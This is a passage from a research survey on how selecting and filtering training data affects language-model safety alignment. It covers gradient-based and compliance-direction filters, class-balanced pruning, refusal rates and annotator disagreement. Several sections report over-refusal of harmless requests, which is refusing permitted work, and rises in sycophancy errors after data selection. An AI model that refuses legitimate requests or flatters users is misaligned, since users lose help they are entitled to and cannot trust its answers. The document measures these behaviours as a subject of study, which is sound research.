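Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use the size of each example's gradient to judge how strongly it would change the model. Their selector drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps those whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 everyday instructions. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful test requests. This rose to 12.7% after training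 on a random fifth of Dolly and to 5.8% after training on the fifth nearest the median. In a longer experiment with four datasets in sequence, the average was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with their method.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, use the model's internal activity instead. They found that a model fine-tuned on harmless data could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but became more compliant in general. DataShield therefore compares a model's internal activity when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them. It calls the difference a "compliance direction" and scores each training example by how far it would push the model in that direction. Fine-tuning on 10,000 Dolly examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 11.0% to 80.5%. With the highest-scoring fifth of the examples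 removed, the rate was 47.0%, so about half of the increase remained. The filtering experiment didn't include a model trained with a random fifth removed.

Both filters make models safer on the tests used, but they remove different kinds of examples. Bach and colleagues found that the Dolly examples with large gradients had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, and that many were classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Zhang and colleagues rated those types of task as low risk, and DataShield flagged long answers to open-ended questions. The two papers used different training settings, which may explain part of the conflict, but neither score is a settled measure of which examples are bad.

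Bach and colleagues conclude that their method filters out mismatched formats rather than unusual content, and so raises no concern about fairness. If that is right, rare topics should be fairly safe. But their audit compared answer lengths and types of task, and some safety-critical answers are short for good reason. "Call an ambulance now" is a short reply for a model that usually writes several paragraphs, so it could have a large gradient and be filtered out.

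The DataShield paper prints three examples that the method rated high risk, although they differ in quality. One is a personal reflection on parenting, which seems harmless and sincere. Another helps a child fake an illness to skip school, which a developer might reasonably remove. The third lists ways to lose money and is corrupted by stray text from an unrelated task at the start.

A filter meant to remove compliance with harmful requests could also remove helpful answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as XSTest's question about killing a Python process. A model needs those answers in its training data to avoid over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues report how often models trained on the filtered data give harmful answers, but not how often they refuse harmless requests.

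### Cases on which people disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because the question is hard and reasonable people have different priorities. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment datasets lose many of these cases when developers filter out examples with low agreement. They compare this to teaching a model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. In one of their examples, a cybersecurity expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. The request could be routine work or preparation for an attack, so a good response might ask whether the person has permission to test the system.

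Suppose five annotators prefer the reply that provides the code and five prefer the reply that asks first. A rule that requires 80% agreement deletes the pair. A majority vote needs a tie-break, which turns an even split into a firm label. A developer could instead train on all ten votes. With a share $a$ of the votes for one response, the average DPO loss on the pair is lowest when

$$\sigma(\beta m) = a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta m = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

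For an even split, the best value is $m = 0$, which leaves the model's relative preference between the two replies as it was before training. For a 70–30 split, $\beta m$ is about 0.85, a mild preference. If the developer deletes the pair, the model's behavior depends on other pairs, most of which may favor direct help. Keeping the votes therefore preserves some information, but the model can learn from them to ask about permission only if one of the replies does so.

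Bao and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that filtering removes value conflicts, and do not measure how many it removes. They ran a pilot test with 91 prompts that involve conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Four models handled the difficulty well in 13.7% of their responses, or 27.2% with partial credit. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures, and a language model graded each response only once. In the pilot, these models often missed the difficulty, but this does not show that filtered training data was the cause. A direct test would train one model with the contested pairs and another without them, then compare the two on new cases.

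### Checks that separate the four kinds

A developer can learn more about a high-loss pair by changing something and seeing whether the loss changes. *A Tale of Two Long Tails* (2021) applied this idea to examples that a model was uncertain about, adding altered versions of them during training and tracking how quickly the model learned them. The model learned atypical examples and noisy ones at different rates.

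Altered copies inherit the original label, even if it is wrong. For a small number of safety-critical pairs, a developer could instead write new examples and have people label them from scratch. For the user who mentions the pills while asking about a carpet, the developer might write 20 messages that mention an overdose in the middle of some other question, have them labeled independently, and retrain the scoring models with them included. The original pair's loss should then fall if the pair was correct but rare, and rise if its label was wrong.

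Relabelling examples without showing the annotator the existing labels is also the simplest check for label errors. Kumar and colleagues had their judge model rate each response separately, which reveals pairs in which both are safe or both unsafe. But a judge model may make the same mistakes as the model that produced the high loss, so agreement between them is weak evidence on unusual cases, and a person should look at those.

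Scoring a pair with a larger model helps identify examples that are too hard for the small model. If the larger model's loss is much lower, the label is probably right. A loss that stays high is less informative, because a larger model trained on the same data has still been trained on very few examples of a rare kind.

Disagreement shows up only if the developer keeps individual votes and some information about who cast them. Bao and colleagues suggest looking for low agreement between groups. In the ten-vote example, suppose five of the annotators work in security. If all five prefer providing the code and the other five prefer asking first, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random five-to-five vote would divide that cleanly less than 1% of the time. But a split of at least four to one within each group would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Ten annotators are therefore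 often too few to distinguish a real difference in values from careless labelling.

These checks are impractical to run on a whole dataset. A developer could limit them to pairs that a safety classifier flags and the selector is about to drop. For those pairs, the developer could first look for similar examples with the same answer. A pair that is the only one of its kind has no such matches even if it is correct, so somebody has to read it.

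## What selection has been found to remove and change

Having a person review the doubtful pairs is worth the expense only if selectors discard data a model needs. Researchers have measured this by comparing models trained on selected and unselected data, or by counting what a filter removed. Much of this work uses photographs and web text, but one study from 2026 covers instruction data that includes refusals. Photographs are the least similar to alignment data, but every image is labeled by category, so the losses are easy to see.

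### Whole classes of images

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five selectors with random choice on standard image collections and recorded accuracy on each class as well as the average. One selector, Dynamic Uncertainty, trains a preliminary network, tracks how much the probability it assigns to the correct label fluctuates during training, and keeps the images with the largest fluctuations. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes of small photographs, networks trained on the images it selected had among the best average accuracy. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely, whereas an even cut would have left 50 images of each.

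The selector tended to cut most from the classes where a network trained on all the data did worst. This is likely because the probability the network gives the correct label fluctuates as little for images it always gets wrong, where it stays low, as for easy images, where it stays high. A loss of accuracy in one such class barely changes the average. The network trained on all the data got 35.8% of test images right in its worst class, so getting every image in that class wrong would lower average accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

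Other selectors did less damage, and some did none. GraNd keeps the images that would change the network most early in training, and Forgetting keeps those that the network repeatedly learns and then gets wrong. The researchers developed DRoP. When the network was trained on all the data, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 70.0%.

| Method | Average, half kept | Worst class, half kept | Average, 30% kept | Worst class, 30% kept |
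|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8% | 30.1% | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% | 56.1% | 26.3% |
| GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% |
| DRoP | 63.7% | 45.3% | 57.2% | 34.3% |

Forgetting did better than random choice on the worst class at both budgets. GraNd did slightly better than random choice with half the data but much worse with 30%. With 80%, its worst-class accuracy was 39.0%, higher than with the full collection. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, worst-class accuracy with 30% of the data was 1.0% for both selectors and 8.7% for random choice. The damage therefore depends heavily on the selector and the budget, and it is worst when the budget is small.

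### Two classes on a line

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small example to explain why the worst class suffers. Each data point is a single number. Class 0 follows a narrow bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and class 1 follows a wider one centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common. A classifier picks a threshold $t$ and assigns everything above it to class 1. Its error rates on class 0 and class 1 are then

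$$e_0 = \Phi\left(\frac{-1 - t}{0.5}\right), \qquad e_1 = \Phi(t - 1)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The average error is lowest at $t = -0.17$, where the narrow class has an error rate of 4.8% and the wide class 12.1%. To make the worse of the two rates as low as possible, the classifier has to make them equal, which happens when

$$\frac{-1 - t}{0.5} = t - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = -\tfrac{1}{3} \approx -0.33$$

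Both classes then have an error rate of 9.1%. The average error rate rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%, while the worst class's error rate falls by three points.

Ordinary training minimises the average, so it ends up near −0.17. A developer can move the result to −0.33 by making the class sizes proportional to the standard deviations, which here means one narrow point for every two wide ones. With 200 points in each class and a budget of 200, that means keeping about 67 randomly chosen points from the narrow class and 133 from the wide one.

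Choosing points at random within each class matters. The researchers also tried a selector that removes the points nearest each class's centre, on the theory that typical points teach a model the least. Halving the 400 points this way leaves about 71 narrow points and 129 wide ones, which is close to the ideal split, but the best threshold stays at −0.17. This is because the threshold depends on the points between the two centres, and the selector leaves those in their original proportions. Worst-class accuracy improved when the researchers kept the selector's class totals but chose the points at random.

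A developer who counts the overdose messages left after selection could be misled in the same way. The count might look large enough, but if the selector picked those messages by score, the model may not learn from them what it would learn from a random set of the same size.

### Quotas based on error rates

DRoP applies this idea to real networks. Standard deviations inside a network are noisy and hard to relate to accuracy, so it uses error rates instead. The developer trains a preliminary model on everything, measures its accuracy $r_k$ on each class $k$ using held-out data, and keeps a fraction of each class proportional to its error rate:

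$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1 - r_k)\frac{N_k}{N}$$

Here $d$ is the fraction of the whole collection to keep, $N_k$ is the size of the class, and $N$ is the size of the collection. If a class's quota is larger than the class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the unused part of the quota among the other classes in the same proportions.

Suppose three classes have 1,000 images each, with error rates of 5%, 15% and 60%, and the budget is 1,500 images. The formula first assigns about 94, 281 and 1,125 images. The hardest class has only 1,000 images, so the spare 125 go to the other two in the ratio 1 to 3, for a final split of 125, 375 and 1,000.

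Halving CIFAR-100 with these quotas raised worst-class accuracy by 9.5 points compared with training on everything. Keeping all the data and weighting the loss by each class's error rate raised it by only 5.7 points. These networks trained for 160 epochs, so the smaller gain fits the evidence that loss weights lose their influence over long training. DRoP also improved worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group a model handles worst) on a set of bird photographs in which some combinations of bird and background are uncommon.

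These experiments differ from alignment in several ways. The classes that Dynamic Uncertainty deleted were hard, but each made up 1% of the data, which is 20 times as common as one message in 2,000. An image classifier can't learn to name a class it has never seen, but a language model might handle a missing kind of request by generalising from others. The quotas also require somebody to name each kind of request and collect test cases for it. With ten test cases, a kind whose true error rate is 20% has an 11% chance of showing no errors, and the formula would then give it no training examples.

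### The mix of topics in filtered web text

Web pages don't come with class labels, but a developer can use a classifier to add them. Li and colleagues compared several public collections by using a small model to sort 50 million documents from each into 26 broad themes and 105 finer topics. Three themes made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier had filtered for educational value. Science made up 19% of the collection and health nearly 18%. In CuraWeb, Li and colleagues' own collection, the top three themes made up 26.5%.

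They summarise each mix by its entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of category $k$. The value $2^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

| Collection | Broad themes, out of 26 | Finer topics, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 21.7 | 60.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 70.9 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 69.6 |
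| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 67.4 |
| Dolma3 | 17.0 | 65.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 44.5 |

All five filtered collections are less even than the unfiltered web across broad themes, consistent with the worry about selection. Across finer topics, however, all except FineWeb-Edu are more even than the unfiltered web. In those four, filtering evidently removed a great deal from some very common topics and left the rest better balanced.

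Topic rarity alone doesn't explain what CuraWeb's quality filter removed. The filter scores documents on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and it cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Adult content, online communities, games and reference pages lost the most, while the small categories of religion and apparel lost almost nothing. The main reason for rejecting a document was broken formatting, which has little to do with how common the document's subject is.

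The clearest loss of good material came from crude rules. One widely used rule set discards pages under 50 words and pages on which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters. The second rule removes garbled text, but also pages full of formulas. Applied to CuraWeb's pool with the original thresholds, such rules kept 32.6% of documents. Li and colleagues removed five rules, loosened three and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules, which raised the share kept to 87.3%. They found the problem by labelling every document's topic before filtering.

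None of these figures is detailed enough to measure the loss of safety-critical cases. Losing a category with a 0.05% share would lower the entropy by less than a hundredth of a bit. The shares of broad themes can also mislead. FineWeb-Edu has about twice CuraWeb's share of health text, but a textbook passage on drug toxicity is very different from a message by somebody who has just taken an overdose. Under the rubric for the safety score, content involving "serious issues" such as drugs or violence scores zero, so first-aid advice for an overdose might also score zero.

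### When no filter works best

A developer who trains a large enough model for long enough may do better with no filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter required only a few common English words and kept half of the sample. The strictest, used for the DCLM collection, kept 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often for many passes.

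Small models did better on filtered text, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Larger models reached that point sooner. Deliberately adding junk did little harm. Adding documents with their words shuffled into random order even improved the 330-million-parameter model in most cases, presumably because related words still appeared together.

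The training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one standard filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The researchers project that the whole of Common Crawl would overtake that filter at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Until then, they expect filtering to remain useful whenever computing power is limited. Part of the advantage of unfiltered text in their small experiments comes from the scarcity of filtered text. Keeping 2.1% of 670 million tokens leaves only 14 million, which a model has to repeat hundreds of times to train for as long.

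The main measure was loss averaged over three sets of ordinary English text, which gives little evidence of whether selection helped or hurt performance on rare cases. The quality filters that Nait Saada and colleagues tested, for example, hurt models mainly on the lowest-scoring tenth of a target.

Mohri and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model that suggests what an average might hide. A linear model has room for $r$ patterns and learns from several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. Its lowest possible average error is

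$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{k} s_j^2 \;+\; \text{noise}$$

where $k$ is the number of patterns in the data and $s_j^2$ is the strength of the $j$th strongest. A model with room for all $k$ patterns has nothing left in the sum, so unrelated tasks cost it nothing. A smaller model loses the weakest patterns. If the tasks differ only in how common they are, and their outputs don't overlap either, a pattern's strength is proportional to its share of the data, so the rarest tasks are the first to go. Giving up a task with a 0.1% share would add to the average only a thousandth of the error that the model would have if it learned nothing.

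This result is reassuring about large models, but its assumptions fit alignment data poorly. The owner's and the neighbour's messages about a barking dog overlap almost completely, so a model can't route them to separate components. Bad alignment examples also tend to pair a normal prompt with a wrong response. Mohri and colleagues expect this type of error to do real damage, and give the example of a text that repeatedly names Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such contradictions when they searched Common Crawl for material on four academic subjects. Preference datasets probably contain a higher proportion, because some of their labels are misjudged or reversed.

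### Refusals after selection

The most direct evidence on alignment data comes from Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*. Their pool of about 300,000 prompts and responses covered general instructions, reasoning, code, factual questions, advice and safety refusals. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and used no preference training. Each selector scored examples during training and kept the highest-scoring ones until it reached its token budget. All other settings, including the number of training steps, were the same for every selector, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

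The loss-based selector kept examples the current model predicted badly. The quality-based selector kept those scored highest by a judge model or similar measure for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The diversity-based selector chose examples with a wide range of meanings. The table shows results when each kept 10% of the pool's tokens. The last row shows attribute matching, the researchers' own remedy.

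| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average answer, tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4 |
| Attribute matching | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2 |

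The loss-based and quality-based selectors both beat random selection by about three points or more on the task score, but that score alone would not show a developer how differently the resulting models handle harmful and sensitive requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model trained on the loss-based selection would fail to refuse 231, compared with 188 after random selection and 149 after quality-based selection. Out of 1,000 harmless but sensitive requests, it would refuse 113, compared with 96 after random selection and 144 after quality-based selection.

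Compared with random selection, quality-based selection made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The gap between its refusal rates for the two kinds of request was 70.7 points, nearly the same as the 71.6 points after random selection, so the model was more cautious but about equally able to tell them apart. After loss-based selection, the gap fell to 65.6 points because the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

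### More refusals in the data, fewer in the model

Zeng and colleagues labelled the examples and compared each selection with the pool to check whether the loss-based selector had thrown out the refusals. Refusal wording was 1.25 times as common in the loss-based selection as in the pool, and 1.47 times as common in the quality-based selection. Both selections also contained many more long answers, and more answers that agreed with the user's assumptions.

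Those ratios compare shares of examples, but the budget was set in tokens. If the examples in the loss-based selection were 30% longer on average, about 23% fewer of them would fit in the budget, and the selection would contain roughly as many refusals as a random one. Either way, a shortage of refusals doesn't explain why the model refused fewer harmful requests.

There are at least two other explanations. A loss-based selector may favour ambiguous safety cases and refusals in unusual formats, as the researchers suggest, and these might teach the general rule less well than ordinary refusals do. Or the extra examples that go along with the user may have made the model more compliant, which would fit its higher rate of sycophancy errors. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

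It also doesn't show what happened to particular kinds of refusal. Suppose 5% of the pool's examples were refusals and a selector kept 30,000 examples. Random choice would keep about 1,500 refusals, and a selector with a ratio of 1.25 would keep 1,875. Those 1,875 could easily include several hundred extra refusals to write malware and none about overdoses.

There is some reason for caution about the size of the effects. The paper gives the variation between runs for the task score but not for the refusal rates. It also combines eight behaviours into one drift score, which it defines as

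$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\Delta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

when every behaviour has equal weight. $\Delta_j$ is the change in a behaviour compared with random selection, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation across runs with random selection. The reported score for the loss-based selector is 0.42. Its refusal rate on harmful requests changed by 4.3 points, so on this formula $\sigma_j$ would have to be at least 10 points, and a 4.3-point change would be well within the noise. More likely the researchers calculated the score on some other scale. The separate behaviours are therefore the better guide, and another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

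### Matching attributes as well as scores

Zeng and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty for changing the mix of behaviours. Each example gets labels for features such as answer length, type of refusal, hedging, agreement with the user and subject. The selector then looks for the set $S$, within a budget $B$, that maximises

$$\sum_{x \in S} s(x) \;+\; \lambda\, c(S) \;-\; \rho\,\lVert \mu(S) - \mu(P) \rVert^2$$

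Here $s(x)$ is any ordinary score, such as quality, and $c(S)$ rewards coverage. The vectors $\mu(S)$ and $\mu(P)$ list the share of each attribute in the chosen set and in the pool, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\rho$ weight the last two terms. The selector takes the highest-scoring examples when $\rho = 0$ and there is no coverage term, and it reproduces the pool's mix of attributes when $\rho$ is very large.

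In practice, the method adds one example at a time and adjusts each candidate's score based on the examples already selected. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the pool but 8% of the set so far, and $\rho$ is 10. The next refusal's score then drops by 2 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.6. If refusals were only 2% of the set, the score would rise by 0.6 instead.

When built on the quality score, this method kept nearly all of the gain in task score and brought both refusal rates back to within a point of random selection. Balancing topics alone did much less. It reduced a measure of how much answers had lengthened from 12.3 to 10.8, while the full method reduced it to 3.1. A selection can therefore cover the right subjects and still teach a different style of answer. The diversity-based selector, which covers different meanings, also stayed close to random selection on refusals, but it gained only 1.5 points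 in task score.

Attribute matching would protect common behaviours much better than rare ones. The penalty squares each difference in share, so a three-percentage-point excess of refusals contributes 0.03², or 0.0009. If a kind of case with a 0.05% share had its own label and disappeared, it would contribute 0.0005², which is 3,600 times less. The method also copies the pool's proportions, so it can't correct a shortage that already exists in the pool.

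### Effects on later training

*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), by the same three researchers, concludes that a selector that appears to work well at one stage of training can slow later learning, make the model forget more and weaken its performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. The researchers recommend that developers report how the selected data affects a model's ability to keep learning, as well as the immediate gain.

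If so, testing a model right after supervised fine-tuning could miss part of the damage. Later preference training might repair a weak refusal or weaken it further. But slower learning and forgetting are general effects, and a rare safety case could fare better or worse than they suggest.

### Restoring refusals with 700 examples

Other work suggests that a model may need very little safety data if the selector picks it well. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal was high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

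Their selector scores each training example by the size of that drop and keeps the examples with the largest drops. It kept 700 of the 40,000 examples in a safety collection called WildJailbreak. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the 700 and, for comparison, on the full collection and on two other selections. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 7-billion-parameter model.

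| Training data | Examples | Direct requests, JailbreakBench | Disguised requests, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| Full collection | 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | about 21,600 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% |
| Chosen by a judge model | about 5,600 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
| Chosen by the drop in refusal | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |

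The selector discarded over 98% of the safety data, but the models still lost most of their harmful behaviour. They also kept slightly more of their general knowledge than models trained on the full collection. This is evidence against the worry that selection loses rare safety-critical cases. Yin and colleagues argue that the models could already recognise harmful requests and needed only a few examples to act on that ability. Where that is true, a developer doesn't need an example of every kind of danger.

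However, the selector looked for the cases on which the model's behaviour was most inconsistent, which is the opposite of matching a typical target. The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so some of the success may come from fine-tuning on any safety data. It doesn't test for over-refusal either, and a model that refused nearly everything would also do well on both benchmarks.

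On disguised requests, training on the 700 examples left three times as many harmful answers as training on the full collection in one model, and six times as many in the other. Using less data may still be worthwhile if the extra failures are spread evenly over all kinds of request, but not if they are concentrated in a few severe kinds. An overall rate of harmful answers can't distinguish these cases.

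### What each study measured

None of these six studies measured a rare safety category. They differ in how finely they divided their results.

| Study | Data | Finest division of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Vysogorets and colleagues | Labelled images | Each class, and groups within classes |
| Li and colleagues | Web text | Shares of 105 topics |
| Mohri and colleagues | Web text | Average loss on three text sets, and general benchmarks |
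| Zeng and colleagues | Instructions and refusals | Overall rates of refusal and over-refusal |
| *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* | Several stages of fine-tuning | Later learning, forgetting and robustness |
| Yin and colleagues | Safety examples | Overall rates of harmful answers on two benchmarks |

The image study's measurements and the refusal study's data come closest to what is needed, and combining the two approaches would not be difficult. In a pool of 300,000 messages, a kind that makes up 0.05% has about 150 examples, of which a random tenth of the pool would contain about 15. Researchers could label those 150, count how many each selector keeps, and test the models trained on each selection on new messages of the same kind.

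## Whether models handle rare cases they have few examples of

The third premise is that the model can't work out the right response from the rest of its training data. If it could, losing most of those 150 messages would matter little. The premise is provably true of some learning problems and false of others, so whether it holds here depends largely on which kind a dangerous request resembles.

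### Feldman's theory of single examples

Image classifiers often fit nearly all their training labels, including those of odd and mislabelled pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why this can be the best strategy. The theory has four assumptions:

1. The data is a mixture of many separate kinds of case, each with one correct label.
2. The learner doesn't know beforehand how common any particular kind is.
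3. For many kinds, the learner can't predict the label from examples of other kinds.
4. A learner that fits one example of a kind will usually give the same label to the rest of that kind.

In the simplest version, where all cases of a kind are identical, Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least

$$\text{lowest possible error} + \sum_{\ell \ge 1} \tau_\ell\, m_\ell, \qquad \tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}$$

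Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ is the share of all cases that belong to a randomly chosen kind, and $m_\ell$ is the number of kinds that appear $\ell$ times in training and that the learner gets wrong. $\tau_\ell$ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a kind that has appeared $\ell$ times. Each example that is the only one of its kind and that the learner fails to fit therefore adds $\tau_1$ to its error.

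Suppose a developer has 1,000 training requests, and a coin flip decides whether the right response to each kind of request is to help or to refuse. Half of all requests come from 500 uncommon kinds, each making up one in 1,000 requests. The other half come from 500,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. On average, about 684 kinds will appear exactly once in the training data.

| Kinds | Seen exactly once | Share of future requests | Extra error if the model never learns them |
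|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 184 | 18.4% | 9.2 points |
| Very rare | 500 | 0.05% | 0.025 points |

The best possible learner gets 34% of future requests wrong, because it has to guess on every kind it hasn't seen. Without the examples that are the only one of their kind, it gets 43% wrong. Nearly three quarters of those examples are almost useless for average accuracy, but nobody can tell which ones from a single appearance, so the learner has to fit them all. A selector that treats isolated examples as noise and deletes them before training raises the error rate as much as failing to fit them does.

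Feldman calculated that with a more realistic spread of frequencies, about 17% of 50,000 training examples would be the only ones of their kind. Failing to fit them would add about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 15%. In another of Feldman's calculations, limiting how well the learner could fit such examples added 1.5 points of error in a group with 50,000 examples, but 3.5 points in an otherwise identical group with only 10,000.

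The result still holds when some labels are wrong, as long as the label on a single example is more likely to be right than any alternative. If 30% of labels in a two-way choice are wrong, the penalty for ignoring a single example falls to 40% of what it would be if every label were right. Some penalty remains even in preference data as noisy as the label audit found.

Most of this depends on the third assumption. In the table's example, if the learner could guess the right response to an unseen kind 95% of the time instead of 50%, losing all the single examples would add only 0.9 points of error. The theory also counts every mistake equally, while a developer may care more about mistakes on some of the very rare kinds. But the training data includes only about 500 of the 500,000 very rare kinds to begin with, so a developer with any realistic budget has to rely on the model to generalise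 to the others.

Feldman proposed measuring this reliance by training a model many times with an example and many times without it, then taking the difference between how often the model gets that example right in each case. A large difference means that the model has memorised the label and could not have inferred it from the other examples. Feldman reports that in later image experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, the memorised examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correct but unusual ones, and removing them lowered accuracy significantly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that instead used a penalty to prevent an image classifier from memorising. The classifier then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

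### Facts, rare tasks and combinations

The theory applies most directly to language models when the right answer follows no pattern, as with a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from other people's birthdays. For such facts, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate from the share of training prompts that appear exactly once. The derivation builds on Alan Turing's use of the fraction of examples seen once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. In the example above, the fraction is 68.4% and the chance is 68.3%.

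According to Badhe and colleagues, alignment training encourages models to hedge or abstain when a question concerns a rare fact. This is sensible when someone asks for an obscure person's birthday, but not when someone has just swallowed a bottle of pills and needs help.

Larger models seem to need less repetition to learn rare tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added invented tasks to the pretraining data of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. In a simpler experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 training steps and then reintroduced it in a single batch. Small networks learned a little from the batch and lost it once training on common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned, so their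 learning accumulated each time the task reappeared. The results suggest that once a large network has mastered the common tasks, training on them produces only weak updates, which no longer overwrite what it learned about the rare one.

A model can also handle a new case by combining things it learned separately. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025), small networks had to add three handwritten digits, some of which were rare in training. Networks that processed each digit separately gave accurate sums for combinations they had never seen. In another version of the task, these networks could handle two rare characters together after seeing each only once, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks that took in all three images at once did much worse.

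This is encouraging for the user who asks about a carpet stain and mentions an overdose, since the training data will have included carpets and overdoses separately. However, the parts of a sum all count equally, whereas the overdose should take priority over the question about the stain. A model that treated the message as a sum might write four paragraphs on the stain and one on the pills.

### A new topic

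A safety-critical case can be new to a model in at least three ways. The topic may be new, as when a model that has learned to refuse requests for malware gets one for counterfeit medicine. The form may be new, as when a user phrases a familiar request as a command, writes it in another language or hides it in a story. Or the case may need a new judgement about what is right, because the response that suits similar messages would be wrong. The neighbour's message about the barking dog is an example.

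The best evidence on new topics comes from Kumar and colleagues, who developed a training method called Staged-Competence and tested it on the pairs that survived their label audit. It has four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt before it has any safety training. An embedding model measures how similar that answer is to the safe response and to the unsafe one. A pair counts as easy if the answer is much closer to the safe response.
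2. The developer sorts the pairs from easiest to hardest and splits them into three equal stages.
3. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and draws from a growing set. The set includes half of the stage's pairs after a quarter of the steps, and all of them by the end.
4. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the frozen copy in the DPO loss.

The fourth step resets the margin $m$ to zero, which gives the model a new training signal and lets it move further from its starting point than ordinary DPO would.

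Staged-Competence uses the same pairs as ordinary DPO and almost the same number of training steps, so it reorders the data without adding coverage, although easier pairs in each stage appear more often because they are available for longer. Kumar and colleagues tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on three public sets of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence, a difference of 13.6 points. A version that kept the growing set of pairs but used one stage and the same frozen copy of the model throughout lowered the rate by 9.7 points.

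The test prompts had a very different mix of topics from the training prompts. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training set together made up 39% of the test set.

| Harm category | Share of training | Share of test | Harmful answers, ordinary DPO | Harmful answers, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
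| Professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
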